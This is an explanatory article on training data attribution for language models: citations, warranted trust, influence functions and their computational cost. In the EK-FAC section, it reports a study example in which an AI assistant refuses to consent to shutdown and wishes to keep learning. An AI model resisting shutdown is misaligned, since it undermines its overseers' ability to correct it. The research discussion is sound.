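# Showing users which sources shaped an AI answer: training data attribution, citations and warranted trust

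## What a source display must do to justify trust

Source attribution for language models means identifying the texts behind a model's answer. AI search products already do a version of this by putting links beside their sentences. Researchers have also developed methods that trace answers back to the model's training documents. Either kind of display encourages readers to trust the answer more. That helps only if readers come to trust right answers more than wrong ones, and a list of sources can fail to achieve this even when every source is genuine.

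### Where an answer comes from

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) released the models with their full training data, so outsiders can look up what the models trained on.

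During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, over and over. The training loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; for a document it is the average over all the tokens. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of documents and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

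$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇ℓ for the gradient. Training on each document slightly changes the same set of parameters. Attribution is hard because the finished parameters contain no record of which document caused which change.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge general corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on far smaller sets of example prompts and answers, along with feedback on its outputs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.6 trillion training tokens in 3.2 billion documents for the largest OLMo 2 assistant. Fine-tuning accounts for 1.6 billion of those tokens, about 0.03 percent.

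A model can also work from documents that a search system fetches when the user asks a question and adds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way. Many search systems rank documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. A rare shared word such as "Needle" counts for far more than a common one such as "built", and the formula doesn't take into account what the sentences mean.

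A model that retrieves a source can still draw on its parameters. Given a page about a building, it may take the date from the page, or it may give the date it would have given without the page. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) therefore describes the origin of an answer as a process that often spans several sources, with database queries and other tools also contributing.

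### Causing an answer and confirming it

Liu and colleagues built a tool that matches a model's words against its training text. They illustrate it with an answer that calls the Space Needle a tower built for the 1962 World's Fair. A reader who wants a source for that claim could use a newspaper article from last month that gives the same date and occasion, but the model cannot have learned the claim from an article published after its training. It might have learned the date from an old travel blog that the reader has never heard of.

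Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an answer, whether or not they caused it. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused it. To test for corroboration, one checks whether the source contains the same words as the answer, paraphrases its claim or logically implies it. The model plays no part in this test, so a newspaper article would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had produced it. To test for contribution, one has to ask what this particular model would have produced had it been trained without the source.

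The encyclopedia article on the Space Needle may well pass both tests. But a page can pass the contributive test and still be wrong. If the model answers 1964 because the travel blog gives that year, a display that names the blog correctly identifies what caused the answer but provides no useful evidence about the tower.

"This source shaped the answer" is therefore a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, posed the question for modern machine learning: how would the model's predictions change if one training example had been missing? The answer is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output when developers retrain it without one document or one group of documents. Researchers usually measure the change in loss. For a document *z*, in the form that Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024),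 in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give,

$$\text{effect}(z) = L(\text{answer};\, \theta_{-z}) - L(\text{answer};\, \theta)$$

where θ₋z are the parameters after retraining without *z*. To take made-up figures, let the model give the token "1962" a probability of 0.9, and let the probability fall to 0.3 after retraining without the travel blog. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 1.20, so the effect is about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the effect is zero and the blog did not matter, however closely its wording resembles the answer. Attribution is faithful when the sources it names did shape the answer in this sense, so that removing them would change it.

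Worledge and colleagues point out that the loss can change a good deal while the meaning of the answer stays the same. They propose a stricter test that counts a source only if removing it changes what the answer claims. By that test, a retrained model has changed its answer if it now writes "1964", but not if it writes "in 1962, for the World's Fair".

The definition is clear, but few people have the computing power to apply it. Scoring each of OLMo 2's documents separately would take some 3.2 billion training runs. Even one run per document would not be enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that retraining on identical data can yield a different model. They define a document's influence as a shift in the distribution of models that training might produce.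 *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. To average it out, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated its experiment with 50 random seeds, so measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs, on a model of 124 million parameters and a corpus of 1,024 short passages.

A further problem is that dozens of differently worded articles may state the same fact, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. If one page about the Space Needle is removed, a model can still learn the date from the others, which is why the definition allows for removing a group.

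Checking whether a retrieved page shaped an answer is easier than checking training data, because one can delete the page from the input and run the model again without retraining. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) fine-tunes models on counterfactual data about passages and other outside material, so that they name what an answer depended on and add "I would not have given this answer without it".

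### Warranted trust and the reliance gap

An accurate account of where an answer came from may still leave readers no better at judging it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust, the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, the model's capacity to keep a stated commitment. For a question-answering system, the obvious commitment is that its answers are true. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. In their example, trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted even when the model is good. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and good-looking software, but a user who trusts a model because of its looks would go on trusting it if someone made its predictions worse without changing the interface.

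Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe a test for whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure users' trust, change the model's real ability by handicapping it or replacing it with a perfect oracle, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

They also argue that a good average is not enough to justify trusting a model to be correct, because users also need access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time is fairly useful if users can tell which answers to believe, but of little use if its errors are random. Sources might help users tell the difference. For example, an answer about the Space Needle that rests on the fair's official records deserves more confidence than one that rests on a forum joke.

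The reliance gap is the share of correct answers that users accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. It is zero for users who accept everything or reject everything, and 100 percentage points for users who accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one. The invented figures below compare an interface with no sources against two source displays. A good decision means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

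| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance gap | Good decisions when 80 of 100 answers are right | Good decisions when 50 of 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 66 | 60 |
| Display A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 78 | 60 |
| Display B | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76 | 70 |

Display A makes people more likely to accept any answer, without helping them tell which answers to believe. When the model is usually right, this raises good decisions from 66 to 78, slightly more than Display B does. On harder questions, where the model is right only half the time, Display A no longer improves decisions, while Display B still does because its users reject more of the errors.

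Real experiments can produce results like Display A's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Adding separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 percent and of wrong advice from 56.2 to 64.6 percent. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. The verdicts were parts of one AI's assessment, not cited documents, so the result is only a parallel to source displays.

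Cruder measures would miss the difference between Displays A and B. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. How often users agree with the AI does not show this either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that appropriate reliance requires both following good advice and resisting bad advice, which researchers often measure separately.

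Part of any reliance gap reflects what users already knew. Someone from Seattle, for example, will accept 1962 and reject 1964 without looking at a source. To account for this, users in most of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers can then count how often good advice corrects a mistaken user, and how often a user who was right keeps their answer despite bad advice. A source display should be judged by how much the gap changes when similar users see the same answers with and without the sources.

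### What a useful display requires

A source display can widen the gap between users' trust in correct answers and their trust in wrong ones only if the sources shaped the answer, or at least support it, and bear on whether it is true. It must also be practical to find such sources for every answer, and users must act on what they see.

To justify trust, a displayed source must either have helped cause the answer or support it. Silvello summarises research on retrieval systems where either can be missing: the cited document does not support the claim, or it is not the one the model relied on. Either is enough because they serve different purposes. A faithful source, one that helped cause the answer, helps explain the model's behaviour, while a supporting source helps a reader check the claim. Someone who only wants to know when the Space Needle was built doesn't need an explanation of the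 model's behaviour.

Researchers can spend days or weeks retraining a model to measure how sources influenced an answer, but a chat service needs to show its sources within seconds. Any practical display of training sources must therefore use an estimate of influence or a substitute such as shared wording. The accuracy of that estimate or substitute limits what the service can claim about the sources it shows.

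Putting a source on the screen does not ensure that people use it. In a study of AI translation, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), every participant saw the original text beside the translation. Their quality ratings reflected how much of the original each translation retained, but only when the original was simple. Reading a source takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and people often turn to an AI answer because they lack one or the other. It may also matter that ordinary readers were never the obvious audience for training data attribution. When Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners, model developers emerged as the key users, with debugging as a main purpose.

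Faithful attribution can most easily fail the requirement that sources bear on whether an answer is true. Some influential documents have no visible connection to the question. *LoRIF* tested its method on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with 1,000 queries. An AI judge rated the top-ranked training example completely irrelevant for 17.8 percent of the queries, compared with 31.7 percent for an older method. In those cases, the estimates may be wrong, or the example may have affected something like phrasing or format. Either way, the example doesn't help a reader judge whether the answer is true.

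False documents are worse, because they look relevant. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants training examples in which caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The model repeated such errors less often after it was retrained without the examples that attribution methods ranked highest, so the methods had found real causes. This helps developers identify the data to delete, but a reader who asks about the cheese may see one of those examples beside the answer "Canada". If the reader recognises the source as unreliable, the display has produced what Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call warranted distrust, and the gap widens. If the reader takes the matching text as confirmation, the display has made a wrong answer more convincing, even though it correctly identified the answer's cause.

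## How influence functions work and what they cost on a full training corpus

An influence function uses the gradients of a finished model to estimate how the model would change if it were retrained without a given document. Retraining OLMo 2 once for each document would take three billion runs, which is infeasible. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning. The formula is short, but most of the later research has gone into reducing the computation it requires, and several of the shortcuts change what the score means.

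### From one document to one answer

Let the corpus hold *N* documents. The aim of training is to make the average loss over them as small as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Call the parameters that achieve this θ\*. Every slope is zero there, because otherwise one more small step would lower the loss further.

Now give one document *z* slightly less weight, by an amount ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ). At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = 1/*N* the document has dropped out altogether. The minimum moves as ε grows, and at each new minimum θ(ε) the slopes must again be zero:

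$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the parameters start to move. The first term becomes *H* dθ/dε, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The second becomes the document's gradient. Hence

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

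If the parameters keep moving in a straight line until ε reaches 1/*N*, removing the document shifts them by 1/*N* times this amount. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss on the answer gives the change in that loss:

$$\text{effect}(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(\text{answer})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The gradient on the left, often called the query gradient, shows how changing the parameters would alter the model's loss on the answer. The training gradient on the right gives the direction in which the document pulled the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them converts that pull into the movement that removing the document would cause. This movement is small where the training loss curves steeply, because the other documents hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. For example, equal pulls in two directions with curvatures of 100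 and 1 produce movements that differ a hundredfold.

A positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, so the document made the answer more probable. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention and notes that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of giving a document more weight. The factor 1/*N* is the same for every document, so researchers who only want a ranking leave it out.

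A model with a single parameter, θ, illustrates the formula. Suppose θ estimates the mean of 100 numbers, and the mean is 3. Let the loss on a number *x* be ½(*x* − θ)², whose slope is θ − *x* and whose curvature is 1. For a training number of 6, the slope at θ = 3 is −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will shift the estimate by (1/100) × 1 × (−3) = −0.0300. The remaining 99 numbers add up to 294, so their mean is 2.9697 and the exact shift is −0.0303. The prediction is slightly off because the formula divides by 100, although only 99 numbers remain.

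Let the "answer" be a new number, 5. The slope of its loss at θ = 3 is −2, so the estimated change in loss is (−2) × (−0.03) = +0.06, compared with an exact change of 0.061. The score is positive because the 6 had moved θ towards 5. For an answer of 1, the score would be −0.06 because the 6 had moved θ away from 1.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation holds only if θ\* is a true minimum and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Both conditions hold for the mean of 100 numbers but usually fail for large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train these networks until the loss stops falling, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

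Flat directions arise because a network with billions of parameters can fit its data equally well with many different settings. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may therefore have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. A direction with zero curvature would require dividing by zero. A curvature of 0.001 multiplies the document's pull in that direction by 1,000, so the score can depend mostly on directions that the training data barely constrain. With negative curvature, the formula moves the parameters towards a peak of the loss instead of a minimum.

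Researchers make two repairs. First, they replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. For the usual training loss, this matrix has no negative curvature. Second, they add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. With λ = 0.1, the direction with curvature 0.001 multiplies the pull by about 10 instead of 1,000. The theory does not determine λ. *LoRIF* followed earlier advice and set it to a tenth of the average curvature in its LoGra runs, while the code released for LoRIF itself uses half the average.

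Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. It is no longer the effect of retraining without the document. They called the new quantity the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

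The term *D*ᵢ measures how far the model's predictions on training document *i* have moved from those of the finished model. The middle term lowers the objective when the model predicts document *z* worse, and the last term penalises any movement of the parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains why this objective doesn't require training to have reached a true minimum. The *D*ᵢ terms and the last term are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the trained parameters minimise the objective before the term for *z* is added, however early the developers stopped training.

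Suppose a source display gives a travel blog a high influence score for the answer that the Space Needle dates from 1962. The score means roughly that the answer would become less likely if someone adjusted the finished model to predict the blog a little worse while holding its other predictions nearly fixed. We can't tell from the score whether the model would have learned the date without training on the blog, because the rest of training might have gone differently. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expected such scores to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a general reorganisation of what the model represents.

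### Making the curvature affordable

Even the repaired formula requires far too much computation and memory to evaluate directly. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the curvature matrix has about 10²¹ entries, which would take up about two million petabytes at two bytes each. Earlier researchers avoided storing the matrix by using repeated approximation to solve for the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

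The alternative that needs the least compute is to leave out the curvature. Replacing *H* with the identity matrix turns the score into the dot product of the document's gradient and the answer's gradient, which is large when both would move the parameters in the same direction. This score, called gradient similarity, weights all parameter directions equally, including those that affect nearly everything the model writes, so a document can score highly for reasons that have little to do with the answer's subject. *Steering by Influence* describes the curvature correction as favouring concept-specific influence over such broad disturbances.

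K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stores a compact approximation of the curvature. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector by a grid of weights. For one token, the gradient for those weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input and the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC therefore stores two matrices per layer, one describing how the inputs vary together and one doing the same for the output slopes. Combining the two approximates the curvature within the layer. K-FAC ignores the curvature between layers.

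A layer of OLMo 3 with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about two quadrillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have 138 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the curvature along each one by measuring it again from the data, which takes another pass over the training text.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. In their best-known example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to go on learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply and little else. One was about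 Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about a coalition government in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal does not want its crew to leave, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert. These passages suggest where the model picked up the theme of wanting to survive, but they would puzzle a user who expected a citation.

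Influence was spread over many passages. A few scored far above the rest, but no small group accounted for the model's behaviour. Influence also fell almost to zero when a passage contained the same key phrases as the answer in reverse order. By that pattern, a sentence that names the Space Needle and then its date could score highly for an answer in the same order, while one that gives the date first would score close to zero, although a human reader would accept either as a source.

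EK-FAC solved the curvature problem, but the formula still needs a gradient for every training document. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the corpus. In some searches they kept only passages that shared distinctive words with the query, which can discard influential text that is phrased differently. In others they scored dozens of queries together, so they could use each training gradient for all of them. They also limited the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold much of a language model's parameters, and left out the attention layers.

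That last shortcut may miss fairly little of the influence. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that the attention layers of a very small model held 25 percent of the analysed parameters but contributed 14.5 percent of the influence. The paper also extends EK-FAC to models trained in several stages, which matters for chatbots because Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretraining, not fine-tuning.

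### Compressing the gradients

Saving the gradients would avoid recomputing them. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes for a single document. Saving one for each of OLMo 2's 3.16 billion documents would take about 200 exabytes, or 200 million terabytes.

Random projection makes the gradients small enough to store. Each number in the compressed gradient is a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in the original, and the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the originals. With 65,536 two-byte numbers per document, each gradient takes 131 kilobytes instead of 64 gigabytes. The gradients for all 3.16 billion documents take about 415 terabytes, which a large company can store.

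The table of random weights can itself be impractically large. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculated that compressing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would need a 128-terabyte table. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as K-FAC. It compresses a layer's input and its output slope separately and multiplies the two short vectors, so it never builds the full gradient. Its tables take about one gigabyte.

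TrackStar, a method by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines compression with several corrections. It turns each document or answer *z* into a vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla \ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and then scales the vector to length one. The score of a document is the dot product of its vector with the answer's. Reading the formula from the right, the method first divides each parameter's slope by √*V*, its typical size during training, so that a few parameters with very large slopes do not dominate. *P* is the random projection to 65,536 numbers. *R* approximates the curvature after compression. Each of the two vectors carries the inverse square root of *R*, so their product contains the full inverse, as in the original formula.

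Chang and colleagues estimated *R* from a weighted mix of the training gradients and the gradients of their test questions. Without this mix, the top documents often matched the wording of the question template more than the fact being asked about. In their main search of web text, the test-question gradients received 99 percent of the weight.

Scaling the vectors to length one also keeps documents with very large gradients from ranking near the top for almost any question. Suppose an answer's vector is (1, 1), one document's is (10, 0) and another's is (2, 2). The plain dot products are 10 and 4, so the first document ranks higher even though the second points in the same direction as the answer. After scaling, the scores are 0.71 and 1, and the second document ranks higher. However, a scaled score no longer estimates how much the loss on the answer would change, so TrackStar can support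 a display that lists the most influential documents but not one that says a document contributed, for example, 12 percent of an answer.

Chang and colleagues used this method to search the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model without first filtering it by shared words. The corpus contains 365 million passages, with 160 billion tokens in total. They had to compute and compress each passage's gradient only once. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take up about 48 terabytes.

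*LoRIF* compresses gradients further. After projection, the gradient for one layer is still a small grid of numbers, which LoRIF replaces with one column and one row whose product approximates it. For the OLMo 3 layer described above, a typical projection leaves a grid of 32 by 86, or 2,752 numbers, while the column and row together need only 118. The approximation is rough, but it saves space that can be used for a larger grid, and in LoRIF's tests an approximated larger grid worked better than an exact smaller one.

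Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid computing gradients for most of the corpus. They compute gradient similarities for a sample of documents and questions, then train a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. The encoder can then turn the text of any document into a short vector. Storing 512 numbers for each of 3.16 billion documents would take only about 3 terabytes at two bytes a number. However, the scores are a step further from the leave-one-out effect, because the encoder approximates a similarity that already omits the inverse Hessian. The encoder also performs significantly worse on kinds of text that it did not see in training.

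### Following the training run, or running it backwards

All these methods start from the finished model and treat the corpus as if the model had read it all at once. In fact a model reads its documents in order, and each step changes the effect of the steps before it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for following this process. If the model read document *z* at step *s* of a run with *T* steps, then

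$$\text{effect}(z) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L(\text{answer};\, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla \ell(z;\, \theta_s)$$

Leaving out the document displaces the parameters by η∇ℓ, the step it would have caused. Each later step multiplies this displacement by (I − ηH). In the one-parameter model, with step size 0.1 and curvature 1, every later step shrinks the displacement by a tenth, so 35 percent of it remains after ten steps. The formula therefore gives different scores to two identical documents used at different times in training. It also doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it avoids computing an inverse Hessian.

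MAGIC calculates this product exactly, by differentiating the answer's loss back through the entire training run. SOURCE, proposed in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), whose open-source library *Bergson* includes both methods, advise using the most exact method that time and computing power allow. Both methods need copies of the model saved during training. Companies that publish a model usually release only the final copy, in which case outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

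Most earlier methods of this kind also assumed the simple update rule θ − η∇ℓ. But developers train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues adapted the attribution formula to AdamW, which raised its agreement with actual retraining by 10 percent to more than 300 percent, depending on the model and settings.

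Another group of methods reverses the calculation. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a model's answer and make two altered copies of the model. Ten small training steps make the answer more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. The researchers then measure both copies' loss on every training passage and rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses. The method rests on the hypothesis that if learning the answer changes how well the model predicts a passage, then learning the passage probably changed how likely the answer was. The ranking does not distinguish passages that encouraged the answer from passages that discouraged it.

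This approach is simple because it needs no gradients for individual training passages. But it requires two passes over the whole corpus for each answer, which Berdoz and colleagues call impractical for industrial models. By the usual rule of thumb, measuring the loss on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Explaining a single answer would then take about two-thirds as much computation as training on the entire corpus once.

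### Measured costs

The most careful methods take a lot of computing time even on tiny corpora. In *dattri-LLM*, a paper on another software library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on 512 training passages of 128 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens in all. Each method had to score the passages for 64 test texts on one B200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 183 gigabytes of memory. The times exclude training the model.

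| Method (library) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| EK-FAC (dattri-LLM) | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC (Bergson) | 171 s | 4,560 s | too little GPU memory |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 846 s | 28,026 s | too little disk space |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 1,265 s | too little GPU memory | too little GPU memory |

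EK-FAC took 57 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model, on a collection of text shorter than a novel. The run time also depends heavily on the software. In the two EK-FAC rows, dattri-LLM ran the same method about ten times as fast as Bergson on the two smaller models.

At larger scale, recurring costs matter most. Choe and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC cannot store the full gradients, so it has to recompute them for each new batch of answers. For 256 answers, it would need 11,300 hours on an A100, an older GPU. At their quoted price of $4 an hour, that is about $45,000, or $177 per answer.

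LoGra computes the gradients once and stores them in compressed form, which takes 3.5 terabytes. At the speeds Choe and colleagues report, building this index takes about 59 hours on one GPU, and scoring 256 answers then takes about 105 minutes and costs roughly three cents per answer. The price is this low only when LoGra scores many answers together, because the computer has to go through the entire index however many there are. At the speed they measured for batches of four, scoring just four answers would take about 81 minutes.

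*LoRIF* reports one-time and recurring costs separately for several models. All runs used one H200 GPU, except that computing the gradients for Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model, took two. A gibibyte (GiB) is slightly more than a gigabyte.

| Method and model | Training examples | Paid once | Kept on disk | Paid for each new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, GPT-2 small | 233,000 | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours for 487 queries |
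| LoGra, GPT-2 small | 233,000 | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 seconds for 487 queries |
| LoGra, OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 million | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds for 1,000 queries |
| LoRIF, OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 million | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 seconds for 1,000 queries |
| LoRIF, Apertus 70B | 3.8 million | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 seconds for 1,000 queries |

Compression reduces the recurring work but not the one-time work. LoRIF and LoGra both needed 68 hours on OLMo 3, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. A more accurate LoRIF setting needed 72 hours, 647 GiB and 470 seconds per batch. The tests on the two larger models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, used only fine-tuning examples, which are a tiny part of a model's training text. They used at most 1,024 tokens of each example for OLMo 3 and 512 for Apertus.

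The encoder in *Influcoder* also reduces the one-time computation. In a test with 66 questions and 5,473 training examples, setting it up took 462 seconds and scoring took under 7, compared with 2,607 seconds for LESS, a method that uses gradients from a small add-on to the model. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the encoder processed examples 35 times as fast as LoGra. Compared with running LoGra on a smaller stand-in model, the encoder made up for its set-up time after about 25,000 examples, far fewer than a pretraining corpus contains.

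The library from Quirke and colleagues can either save compressed gradients for later questions or compute each training gradient, score it against a fixed list of questions and discard it. The second option needs very little storage and no lossy compression, and it suits a researcher who knows all the questions in advance. A chatbot's operator doesn't know what users will ask, so they need the saved gradients.

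### What stops a chatbot from doing this for every reply

Building the index would be expensive but possible for a large developer. The fastest EK-FAC run that Liu, Zhou and colleagues report for a 32-billion-parameter model processed 16.1 passages of 512 tokens per second on four H200s. At that rate, one pass over 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 620,000 GPU-hours, or five days on 5,000 GPUs. The developer would have to repeat this for every new version of the model, even after modest fine-tuning, because the gradients depend on the parameters.

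The bigger obstacle is how long a user would have to wait. In *LoRIF*'s tests on GPT-2, LoGra spent 96 percent of its scoring time loading gradients, at about 3 gigabytes per second. Reading a 415-terabyte index at that speed would take about 38 hours. To do it in three seconds, an operator would need about 45,000 machines reading in parallel. Even with heavier compression, the wait would be long. If LoRIF's most compact OLMo 3 index were scaled up proportionally to cover 3.16 billion documents, it would take up about 125 terabytes, and one machine would need 14 hours to score a batch.

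An attribution service, like a search engine, could answer a query without reading its whole index. Once every document is a vector, finding the most influential ones is a nearest-neighbour search, and *Bergson* already connects to software that finds approximate matches without comparing every pair. This could greatly shorten the wait, at the risk of missing some of the top documents. But TrackStar's corpus, the largest that any of these experiments searched in full, has 160 billion tokens, about 3.5 percent as many as OLMo 2's. Fast search would also not remove the errors from compression and from the repaired Hessian.

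Longer replies take more work to trace. These methods usually add up the gradients of all the tokens in an answer and return one ranking for the whole answer. A reader who wants to know where the date of the Space Needle came from needs a ranking for that sentence alone, so a reply with ten factual claims requires ten queries. An operator could save money by scoring replies in large overnight batches. This would be fast enough for a developer tracing a harmful answer back to its training data, but the sources would reach users hours after they had decided whether to believe the reply.

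## Do influence scores find the documents that mattered?

Researchers have checked influence scores by retraining small models and running tests that need less compute on large ones. The scores find relevant text far more often than chance would. But when the answer is a fact, most of the top-ranked documents do not state it, and deleting influential documents often leaves the model's behaviour about the same.

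### Testing scores by retraining

The most direct test is to delete the top-ranked documents, retrain the model and see whether its output changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes a version that uses 100 test examples a model classifies correctly. For each one, researchers delete the training examples ranked most influential, retrain several times with different random choices, and check whether the new models get it wrong. A fair test compares the result with deleting an equal number of random documents, because any retraining changes a model a little.

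This test covers only the top-ranked documents. A method can fail it despite ranking the documents correctly, because the retrained model may still learn the same fact from other pages.

The linear datamodeling score checks the scores of all the documents together. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed it for comparing attribution methods. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. They predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the documents in its subset, and then compare the predicted order of the models with the actual order:

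$$\text{LDS} = \operatorname{Spearman}_j\Big(\sum_{z \in S_j} \text{score}(z),\; f(S_j)\Big)$$

Here *f*(*S*ⱼ) is the output of the model trained on subset *S*ⱼ, such as the probability it gives to "1962". Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the scores for three subsets add up to 5, 3 and 1, and the models trained on them give "1962" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. The scores correctly rank the first model highest but swap the other two, so the correlation is 0.5.

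The software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models for this test, each trained on a random half of the data. Other versions need hundreds, which *DATE-LM* calls infeasible for larger language models.

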